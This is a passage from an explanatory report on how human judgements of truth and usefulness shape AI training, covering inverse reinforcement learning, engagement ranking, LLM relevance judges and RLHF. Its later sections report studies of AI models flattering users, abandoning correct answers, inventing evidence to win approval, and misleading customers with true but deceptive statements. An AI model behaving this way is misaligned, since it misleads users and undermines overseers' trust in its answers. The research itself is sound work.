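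The second study, with 509 American participants recruited online, avoided this problem by stating the source's intention. In one of its 24 scenarios, a journalist learns that 463 people attended a politician's rally. He wants either to inform the public accurately or to make the politician look popular, and he reports an attendance of either 499 or 500. Every figure reported in the study was wrong, and participants again had to call each one true or false.

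People's odds of calling a report true were about 13 times higher when the source wanted to inform them than when he wanted to deceive them (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 19.9). For example, if 20% of people called a deceiver's report true, about 77% would call the same report true from a source who wanted to inform them. The odds were also 3.6 times higher for round numbers than for exact ones (2.4 to 5.4), although the exact numbers were always closer to the facts.

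These results let us compare several things that people might mean by "true":

| If "true" means | People should say |
|---|---|
| Exactly matching the facts | "False" every time |
| Close to the facts | "True" more often for 499 than for 500, whatever the intention |
| Close enough for the way the number was meant | "True" more often for 500 than for 499 |
| Sincere | "True" more often for the honest journalist, whichever number he gives |

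The first two meanings don't fit the results. The third explains the preference for round numbers and the fourth explains the effect of intention, so people's verdicts seem to combine the two. The effect of round numbers is less certain, because three smaller preliminary studies did not find it. Those studies didn't specify whether the source was honest, so people may take rounding into account only when they are prompted to think about intentions.

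The study can't show whether people also use "true" to mean "justified", because every source had already learned the correct figure. To test this, researchers would need a source who has good evidence but makes an honest mistake, such as a journalist whose normally reliable counting machine has broken. If people knew the real figure and still called his true, they would be judging his evidence as well as whether his figure matched the facts.

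### Charitable reading and the choice of words

A sceptic could say that people always use "true" to mean a match with the facts, but interpret the same words differently depending on who says them. On this view, people take "500" from an honest journalist to mean "about 500", which is close enough to 463, but judge "500" strictly when it comes from someone trying to inflate the figure. People normally interpret each other this way, and passers-by rely on it when they round the time.

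Charitable reading probably explains part of the effect, but it explains the result for 499 less well, because nobody would normally say 499 to mean "roughly 500". The published coefficients imply that an honest source still had at least nine times the odds of a "true" verdict when the number was exact. However, a journalist who knows that 463 people came and wants to inform the public has no reason to report 499, so some participants may have assumed that he knew something the scenario left out.

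The limited choice of answers is another possible explanation. Participants could answer only "true" or "false", so someone who thought a report was misleading or roughly right had no way to say so, and may have called it false as the closest available criticism. Handley-Miner and colleagues suggest that people use these labels partly to tell others whether a source is reliable. If so, participants could have judged accuracy and honesty separately and combined them only when they had to choose one word.

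The participants also saw honest and dishonest sources one after another, which could have exaggerated the difference, but both effects remained when the researchers counted only each person's first answer. The researchers don't expect intentions to matter when a claim matches the facts perfectly or is wildly wrong, and they tested only English-speaking adults in the United States. The results are good evidence that intentions change what people call true in borderline cases, but not that people have no separate idea of accuracy.

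### What a rater's label measures

Handley-Miner and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback could train language models to use "true" as people ordinarily do. A "true" label from a rater who knows the facts is evidence that the claim is roughly accurate and that nothing about its source bothered the rater, so it doesn't measure accuracy alone. Two raters who agree about every fact may give different labels because one distrusts the source, and averaging labels across many raters would not remove a distrust that most of them share.

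It would be better to ask separately whether a report is accurate and whether it is misleading. One rater could compare the reported number with the real one without knowing who reported it, and another could judge whether the report would mislead a typical reader. For the rally, the first rater would record that 500 is 8% too high, which is correct whatever the journalist intended.

A "helpful" label is harder to separate into its parts. It usually records whether the rater liked an answer or expected it to help, not whether it improved anyone's decision. It probably also includes some judgement of truth, since most people would not call an answer helpful if they thought it was false. Adding a "true" score to a "helpful" score may therefore count both accuracy and trust in the source twice.

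Even with more careful questions, somebody would still have to decide how large an error can be before a claim counts as false. Reporting an attendance of 463 as 500 is close enough for most newspaper readers, but not for a caterer who charges for each guest.

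## Inferring what is useful from behaviour and ratings

A label depends on what the rater means by a word, so a developer might prefer to watch what people do. If Anna reads one article to the end and closes another after a line, the first was presumably more useful to her. Economists call this *revealed preference*. It needs no theory of relevance, because a program only has to record people's choices, work out which goals would explain them, and recommend whatever serves those goals.

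In machine learning, inferring a *reward function* from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward function gives points for each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most points.

Preferences can be inferred from behaviour on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips in Google Maps. The resulting function had 360 million parameters and weighed traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A commuter's route is good evidence of what she wants, and much stronger evidence than a person's choice of reading, because she knows the roads and mostly wants to get to work.

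### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Suppose Anna spends twenty minutes one evening on celebrity gossip and one minute on a letter about her pension. Here are three explanations, each of which would lead a helpful program to do something different:

| Anna's goal | How she pursues it | What to recommend |
|---|---|---|
| To enjoy gossip | She does whatever serves her goal best | More gossip |
| To have enough money in old age | She puts off anything dull | The pension letter first, and gossip only after she has answered it |
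| To avoid gossip and study pensions | She always does the opposite of what would serve her goal | No gossip, and longer pension letters |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of her skill, laziness and bias. Her behaviour π, meaning what she would do in every situation, is then:

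p(R) = π

An observer sees the behaviour π and wants to know the goal R. But for any behaviour and any goal, there is a planner that connects them, because a planner can ignore the goal and always produce that behaviour. For example, Anna might want above all to become a violinist, but read gossip every evening out of a habit unrelated to what she wants.

Watching Anna for longer would not settle the matter. If she installs an app that blocks gossip sites, this seems to favour the second explanation, but a defender of the first could say that she enjoys both gossip and feeling virtuous. The theorem guarantees that some such adjustment is always available, even if the observer knows exactly what Anna would do in every situation.

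### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of its goal and planner. They found that some absurd explanations are about as simple as possible.

One of these explanations gives Anna a point for whatever she does at each moment and nothing for anything else, and assumes she always takes the action with the most points. Any explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, and this one adds only a few lines to a description of it. It also implies that she never makes a mistake.

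Another kind of explanation, such as the third in the table, starts from any explanation of Anna's behaviour and reverses both her goal and her planner, so that she now does whatever scores worst on the reversed goal. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same. They add only two minus signs to the explanation, so favouring simpler explanations barely helps to distinguish what Anna wants from the exact opposite.

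A sensible explanation would probably be longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to say how strong each of Anna's biases is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human goals and planning would need many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and most of their evidence for this is qualitative, but the argument about reversed goals doesn't depend on it.

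Nobody would seriously believe the third explanation. People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they must share what the paper calls *normative assumptions* about what goals a person is likely to have and what counts as a roughly sensible way to pursue them. The theorem shows that we can't learn what Anna wants from her behaviour alone, so anyone who builds a program to infer it has to supply some of these assumptions.

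### Assumptions that narrow the choice

The most common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, like the tourist in the mushroom game. They usually choose what is best for them, and their mistakes are random. This rules out the woman who always does the opposite of what she wants, but it also rules out the woman who puts off anything dull, because random mistakes would not make her choose gossip every evening. The program would wrongly infer that she prefers gossip, and would assign this a higher probability with each evening it observed.

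Developers can instead build particular biases into the planner, such as a preference for immediate rewards. They can also ask Anna what she wants and assume that her answer is some evidence of it, or look at how she makes her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds strong cards and calls a bet from Bob. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that his cards are better. Her reasoning differs between the two cases, even though she makes the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read that reasoning in her code. With a person, we would first have to work out what the processes in the brain represent.

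Even when the assumed planner is right, some ambiguity remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a result that applies to noisily rational behaviour. We can change a reward function as follows without changing what the person does:

R′ = R + γ · Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Here Φ assigns any number of points to each situation, and γ, the *discount factor*, is how much a point that arrives one step later is worth now. Under the formula, Anna gets a bonus for entering a situation and loses it when she leaves. If γ is 0.99 and Φ is 1,000 when her phone is open and 0 otherwise, she gains 990 points by opening it. If she closes it at the next step, she loses 1,000 points, which were worth 990 when she opened it, so the two cancel exactly.

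This is harmless if we know Anna's discount factor, but causes trouble if we are even slightly wrong. Suppose Anna and her sister both have a discount factor of 0.99 and the same goals, except that only Anna has the bonus. They behave identically, so a program has to infer the same goals for both. If the program assumes a factor of 0.98, the bonus no longer cancels in its calculations, and opening the phone is worth 10 extra points, which could outweigh everything else Anna cares about. The program must therefore be badly wrong about at least one of the sisters.

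Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this holds in general. An error about the discount factor or about what each action leads to, however small, can cause a very large error in the inferred goal. An error about how random someone's mistakes are does not have this effect. These are worst cases, and few people have goals as strange as valuing opening their phone at a thousand points. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding strange goals might help, though it would be easy to exclude the true one by accident.

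Other researchers are more hopeful. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), there is also a worst case, in which an almost perfect model of behaviour leads to an enormous error about goals. But under an extra condition, the error shrinks as the model improves:

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average gap between real and assumed behaviour

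The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the goal. Roughly, the condition says that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never makes her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues ran tests with simulated biases and with people playing the game Lunar Lander, and found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred goals. Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a single goal fits the data best, which is usually false. They also object that it is unclear when the condition holds.

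The two results are compatible, and which one matters depends on the person. The guarantee in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers someone who is slightly mistaken about her objective, so that her behaviour fits a goal close to her true one. This reasonably describes an experienced driver. But if the second explanation of Anna's evening is right, her behaviour fits a love of gossip, which is far from what she wants. Her behaviour may also change as she learns more about pensions. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier attempts to model imperfect people assumed that their behaviour stays fixed.

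### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies face this problem. They mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, replies, shares and time spent, yet many users say they regret the time they spend on these services. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that the problem would remain even if a company cared only about making its users happy, and not about advertising, as long as it judged their happiness by their behaviour.

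In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self keeps scrolling whenever the next post is tempting, whatever the reflective self prefers. As a simplified example of what can go wrong, suppose Anna's reflective self decides whether to open an app, and her impulsive self decides when to stop. Her reflective self values the first three posts at 4 points each and the rest at 0, and each post takes time worth 1 point.

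| Posts read per visit | Value of posts | Cost of time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 13 | 12 | 13 | −1 |

As the company makes the app more tempting, Anna reads more and benefits less. At 13 posts she would be better off without it, so the reflective Anna deletes it and her engagement falls to zero. Until then, the company's engagement figures only rise. But more engagement can also be good for her. If the company had found three more posts worth 4 points each, and she had stopped after those, she would have read six posts and gained 18 points. The company can't tell from a rise in reading time whether it has made the app more useful or only more tempting.

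The model is useful because it gives precise conditions under which engagement is misleading. But it counts only the reflective self's values as the user's welfare. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and someone who thinks an hour of silly videos is a fine way to relax might not accept it.

Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with users' stated preferences on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023, 806 users rated posts that the engagement-based algorithm had picked for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts that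 the algorithm picked, but they slightly preferred its choices across all topics, so engagement was some evidence of what they wanted.

Milli and colleagues also examined the effect of ranking posts by what users said they wanted. The posts became less angry and hostile, but users might also have seen more posts from their own political side. Stated preferences are not a perfect guide either, since Anna may ask for articles about pensions and never open one. The algorithm has changed since 2023, so the exact percentages may not describe the current service.

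Behaviour is an even less reliable measure of usefulness when the product itself changes what people do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example of manipulative advertising, a system shows people an advert that plays on their weaknesses, records their purchases, and infers that they really like the product.

### Topical relevance and utility

Designers of search systems have tried to measure relevance since the 1950s. They soon noticed that a document can be about the right subject and still be no help. The information scientist Tefko Saracevic, who reviewed the field in 1975 and 2007, distinguished *topical relevance*, whether a document is about the subject of a search, from *utility*, whether it helps with the task that led someone to search. William Cooper made a similar distinction in the early 1970s. He argued that utility includes a document's quality, novelty and credibility as well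 as its topic, and proposed judging a search system by how much its results were worth to its user.

If Anna searches for "pension transfer deadline", a page that explains pension transfers is on topic. But it is no use to her if she read it yesterday, or if it describes another country's rules. In a 2006 study, Yunjie Xu and Zhiwei Chen tested five criteria inspired by Grice's maxims and found that novelty and topic most influenced whether people judged a document relevant. Reliability and ease of understanding also mattered.

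Most tests of search systems nevertheless measure topical relevance, because it is much easier. A search for a deadline can come from thousands of people with different plans, but an assessor can judge its topic without knowing any of them. Assessors for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests, read a query and a passage and give a grade. Benescu and de Jong (2026), in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, describe the scale used in 2019:

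- 3: the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.
- 2: it has some answer, but this may be unclear or buried among other things.
- 1: it seems related but doesn't answer the query.
- 0: it has nothing to do with the query.

The grades can be surprising. One query asked how McDonald's McDouble differs from its double cheeseburger. A passage that gave little more than the burgers' prices in Manhattan got a 2.

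Researchers then combine the grades into a score for each system. A common one adds up the following for every result, and divides the total by what the best possible order would have earned:

grade / log₂(position + 1)

If a system puts a passage graded 2 first, one graded 3 second and one graded 0 third, its total is 2 + 1.89 = 3.89. The best order would total 4.26, so the system scores 3.89 / 4.26 = 0.91. This is a sensible way to reward systems for putting good results near the top, but it treats each result separately. If the top three results are copies of the same page, each graded 3, they get a perfect score, although Anna learns nothing from the second and third copies.

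Jiaxin Mao and colleagues compared relevance with usefulness in *When Does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?* (2016). People carried out search tasks in a laboratory and rated how useful each result had been to them, while outside assessors graded relevance in the usual way. The two sets of ratings differed, and scores based on usefulness predicted users' satisfaction better. The outside assessors could also judge usefulness, but they needed to see more of what the user had been doing. Encouragingly, this suggests that part of the gap comes from hiding the user's situation from the assessor.

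Pertti Vakkari and colleagues (2019) used a more direct measure than ratings: how much text writers took from each search result for their essays. This works for essays, but Anna might use a page about deadlines without copying any of it.

### Language models as relevance judges

Human assessors are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use language models to grade results. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) tried this with GPT-3.5 and found that the model ranked search systems in much the same order as people did, but warned against dropping human assessors altogether. Upadhyay and colleagues later tested a tool called UMBRELA on 75 entries to TREC in 2024 and concluded that its grades could replace human ones.

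Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, which they revised in January 2026, dispute this. The main evidence on both sides is *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings by looking at every pair of systems:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Across all 75 entries, tau between UMBRELA's ranking and people's was 0.89, so the two rankings differed on only about one pair in eighteen. But some of the entries were poor and easy to tell apart. Among the 15 entries that people ranked highest, tau was 0.56, and the rankings differed on about a fifth of pairs. Researchers who want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones need the top of the ranking to be correct.

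Clarke and Dietz also describe an entry built to exploit automatic grading. Its builders collected results from 15 simpler systems and had a language model grade and order them. UMBRELA ranked the entry 5th, but people ranked it 28th. In a further test, Clarke and Dietz re-sorted the results of every entry using UMBRELA's grades. This consistently improved the entries by human standards, which shows that the grades contain information about relevance. But it also made UMBRELA a much worse judge. Among the top five entries, tau fell to −0.40, meaning UMBRELA ordered seven of the ten pairs the opposite way from people. Twelve entries scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades and between 0.68 and 0.72 with human ones.

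This is strong evidence against using one tool to both sort and grade the results. The evidence about the top 15 is weaker, because people had judged only 27 queries. Good systems are also hard to tell apart, and a second group of human assessors might have disagreed with the first about some of the same pairs.

Benescu and de Jong argue that the human grades are sometimes wrong. When they asked GPT-5.1 to grade the passages from 2019, its average grade was 1.03 answering directly and 1.23 after reasoning, compared with 0.79 from people. They then examined 94 cases in which the reasoning model seemed to have overrated a passage, and judged that people had made the mistake in 89 of them. One query asked for a definition of axon terminals, the endings of a nerve cell. People gave 0 to a passage about the small bulges at the end of an axon that send messages to other neurons, and the model gave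 it 3.

The model does seem right about the axon. But Benescu and de Jong settled the 94 cases themselves, and it would have been better if independent experts had done so without knowing which grade came from whom. The count also leaves out passages that the model underrated.

As a compromise, *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a method that estimates a model's confidence in each grade, so that people need to judge only the uncertain cases. It also cites evidence for and against using models as assessors, including a study in which models agreed with trained assessors better than crowd workers generally did, and another in which a model was fooled into labelling an irrelevant document "perfectly relevant".

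Clarke and Dietz write that only people can judge relevance in a way that reflects real-world utility. Searchers can do this for themselves, but it is less clear that a TREC assessor can do it for a searcher they have never met, with only the query to go on. Mao and colleagues found a gap between such assessors' judgements and those of the people who were searching, so a model that matched the assessors perfectly would have the same gap. It would be more useful to compare models' judgements with the searchers' own, giving the models and the assessors the same information about what each searcher was trying to do.

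### Whether prediction is enough

If a model can predict what people will do, perhaps nobody needs to understand their goals. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025) presents Centaur, the most ambitious attempt so far at such a model. Marcel Binz and colleagues built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks such as gambling, memory tests and learning by trial and error.

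Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than the original Llama did, and better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. On average, it gave roughly 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with roughly 57% for the specialised models. It also did well when the experimenters changed a task's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a game that had two in training.

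Critics doubt that Centaur chooses the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while most people manage about seven. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025) pointed out that Centaur makes each prediction after being given the person's real choices up to that point. When it completed whole experiments by itself, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. The headline results therefore show that Centaur predicts a person's next choice well, which is easier than simulating a person.

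Centaur can still help researchers understand people. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simpler theory predicted badly, and used them to improve the theory until it fitted about as well as Centaur. This works because a good predictor shows how much of the behaviour a theory could explain and where the current theory falls short.

But even a perfect Centaur would not solve the problem of goals and planners. It would give us π, Anna's behaviour in every situation, which Armstrong and Mindermann assumed we already had. It could predict that she will spend twenty minutes on gossip tomorrow, and all three explanations of why would still fit. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to their paper, illustrates this with two physical theories that predict exactly the same observations. An engineer can use either theory because she only needs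 the predictions, but somebody who wants to help Anna also needs to know what would count as helping, and that differs between the three explanations.

Prediction does help once we have decided what to predict. A model could predict whether Anna will be glad next year that she read the letter, what she would choose after a week's thought and some advice, or how much money she will lose if she misses the deadline. These seem much better targets than tomorrow's clicks. But Anna's judgment tonight might differ from her judgment next year, and a developer would have to decide which to trust.

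## Training language models on human judgements of usefulness

Developers who use RLHF have chosen to predict which answer a rater will prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. The researchers first trained the model to imitate good answers to about 13,000 requests, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. Contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 requests, and the researchers used these rankings to train the reward model.

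### One comparison

Suppose Anna pastes in a long letter from her pension scheme and adds, "I think I have until the end of the year to decide about this transfer. Is that right?" The second page gives a deadline of 30 September. The language model produces two answers:

- Pleasing: "Yes, you have until the end of the year. It's very sensible to plan ahead, so take your time."
- Blunt: "No. The deadline is 30 September."

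A rater who only skims the letter chooses the pleasing answer. To learn from this choice, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers the pleasing answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ is the reward model's score for the pleasing answer and r₂ is its score for the blunt one. If these are 0.2 and 0.5, the predicted probability is 43%. The *loss*, which training tries to reduce, is:

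loss = −ln(probability given to the answer the rater chose)

Here the loss is 0.85. Training slightly changes the numbers inside the reward model to raise the pleasing answer's score and lower the blunt answer's. If the scores become 0.49 and 0.21, the predicted probability rises to 57% and the loss falls to 0.56.

Now suppose many raters compare the same two answers, and 70% of them miss the date. The pleasing answer is the choice of 90% of those who miss it and 10% of those who notice it, so it wins 66% of the comparisons. The loss is lowest when the pleasing answer's score exceeds the blunt answer's by ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. More ratings from similar people would only make this estimate more precise. If 30% of raters missed the date, the blunt answer would lead by the same amount.

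The last step changes the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the model they started with. With a common form of this penalty, the best possible result is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

β is the strength of the penalty. If these are the only two possible answers and the model originally gave the pleasing one 20% of the time, it will now give it 49% of the time with a β of 0.5, and 87% with a β of 0.2. Nobody wanted Anna to miss her deadline, and most raters who noticed the error chose correctly.

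The score also can't show why an answer did well. An accurate but curt answer, a vague but friendly one and a persuasive falsehood could all score 2, and training would reinforce each equally. A score of 2 doesn't mean the same thing for different requests, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same request. Adding 10 to both scores would change none of its predictions.

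### Ratings that favour agreement

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

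To see whether human ratings rewarded this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then predicted the human choices with a formula that splits the single score into parts:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ))

φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. αᵢ is how much raters seem to care about that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, which would turn an even choice into one of 56 to 44.

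Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with them to answers that corrected them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure may overstate the preference for sycophancy, because the sycophantic answers were the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model, and a reader may reasonably prefer a detailed answer to a bare "that's wrong". Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than sycophantic answers, but for the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

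### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could raise people's approval of a model's answers without improving the answers. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a computer program.

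The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and paid them more for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and the students had ten. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
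|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 30% | 48% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the reading model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests.

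Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. Passing these tests correlated more strongly with human verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49). When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and their mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

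The models were small, with about seven billion parameters. Few people could read a whole passage of roughly 5,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) in three minutes, and evaluators with more time would presumably catch more errors. But many of the ratings developers collect come from people who spend even less time on each answer.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal,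 which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the signal from users' clicks scores them 0.2 and 1.0. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.92 to 0.46. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.7 to 0.6. OpenAI did not publish its weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment, so we can't tell how much of the change the clicks caused.

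OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

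### True statements that mislead

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied what happens when a model has a reason to please customers who can't check its claims. In a simulated shop, a chatbot helps a customer who wants a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. The chatbot may know that the cheapest product has the feature, know that it doesn't, or have no information about it. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature:

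| What the chatbot knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused about the facts, the researchers compared its claims with its "internal belief", meaning the probability it gave to the statement in a multiple-choice question. Their *Bullshit Index* is:

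BI = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its beliefs or consistently reverse them, as a liar's would. An index near 1 means the claims have little to do with the beliefs. Training raised the index by about 0.29, so the problem seems to have been mostly that the model's claims depended less on its beliefs.

The researchers also estimated how much different kinds of misleading talk harmed customers, on a scale where buying a product without the required feature scores −1 and getting the best deal scores 1. After training, unsupported claims lowered the customer's score by about 0.53 on average. *Paltering*, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, lowered it by 0.89, compared with 0.49 before training. An example is praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, which a fact-checker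 who looked at each sentence separately would miss.

The experiment differs from ordinary RLHF more than its name suggests, because a larger language model played the customers who supplied the preferences for training. Another model classified the misleading statements. It agreed fairly well with the majority of human judges, but those judges often disagreed with each other. The shop also makes deception unusually rewarding, because a customer is happiest to hear that the cheapest product has everything. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what this incentive can lead a model to do than of how often commercial assistants deceive people.

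### Sycophancy in newer models

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. Without special instructions, the model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a set of questions about language research. When users repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, its accuracy was 59.6%. Instructions to put accuracy before agreement raised this to 81.9%, while instructions to put agreement first lowered it to 8.7%.

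About 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it to improve their emails. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model. Another language model graded the finished emails, and their quality did not differ significantly between versions. The large differences in accuracy appeared on factual questions, so the study doesn't show whether people would still prefer the less accurate versions after seeing their mistakes.

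Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it after each stage of training in three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. These are the averages across the three:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
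| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed sycophancy at the start of reinforcement learning, but pointed out that if the ratings had strongly discouraged it, training should have removed it.

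These results weaken the simple explanation that raters' preferences create sycophancy. Human judgements of usefulness could still play a part, because someone also chooses the answers for supervised fine-tuning, and some of those answers may come from older models that were themselves trained on ratings. The three models are also small (three to eight billion parameters), and larger commercial models may differ.

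Ratings that favour agreement can be correct, because the user is sometimes right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that people were slightly more likely to choose answers that validated the user. But ties were common, and the largest differences were often where agreement was appropriate.

Sycophancy scores should be interpreted with caution. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that scores change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and that researchers often rely on automated judges without comparing their judgements with people's. A model that never changed its answer would show no sycophancy of this kind, but it would also ignore good corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) is named for this risk.

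### Separate scores for correctness and helpfulness

Asking raters about each quality separately can stop a pleasant tone from hiding an error. The dataset *HelpSteer2* (2024) has separate scales from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and correctness, among other qualities. Raters can also mark that they are unsure because they could not verify an important claim. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained on these ratings, which scores each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Its developers found that separate scores distinguished real helpfulness from mere length better than a single ranking did.

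Separate scores can also help make a model both more truthful and more helpful. *HelpSteer* (2023), which used an earlier version of the dataset, trained a model to produce answers with chosen levels of each quality. The model scored 0.56 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 0.49 for a model that only imitated good answers. On a general test of helpfulness, it scored 7.54, while models trained on other open datasets with preference methods reached at most 7.21.

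But to choose between two answers, the developer usually has to combine the scores again. Suppose a careful rater scores the pleasing answer about Anna's pension 4 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness, and the blunt answer 2 and 4. With equal weights, the blunt answer wins 6 to 5. If helpfulness counts double, the pleasing answer wins 9 to 8. The developer can't tell from the ratings which weights are right for Anna.

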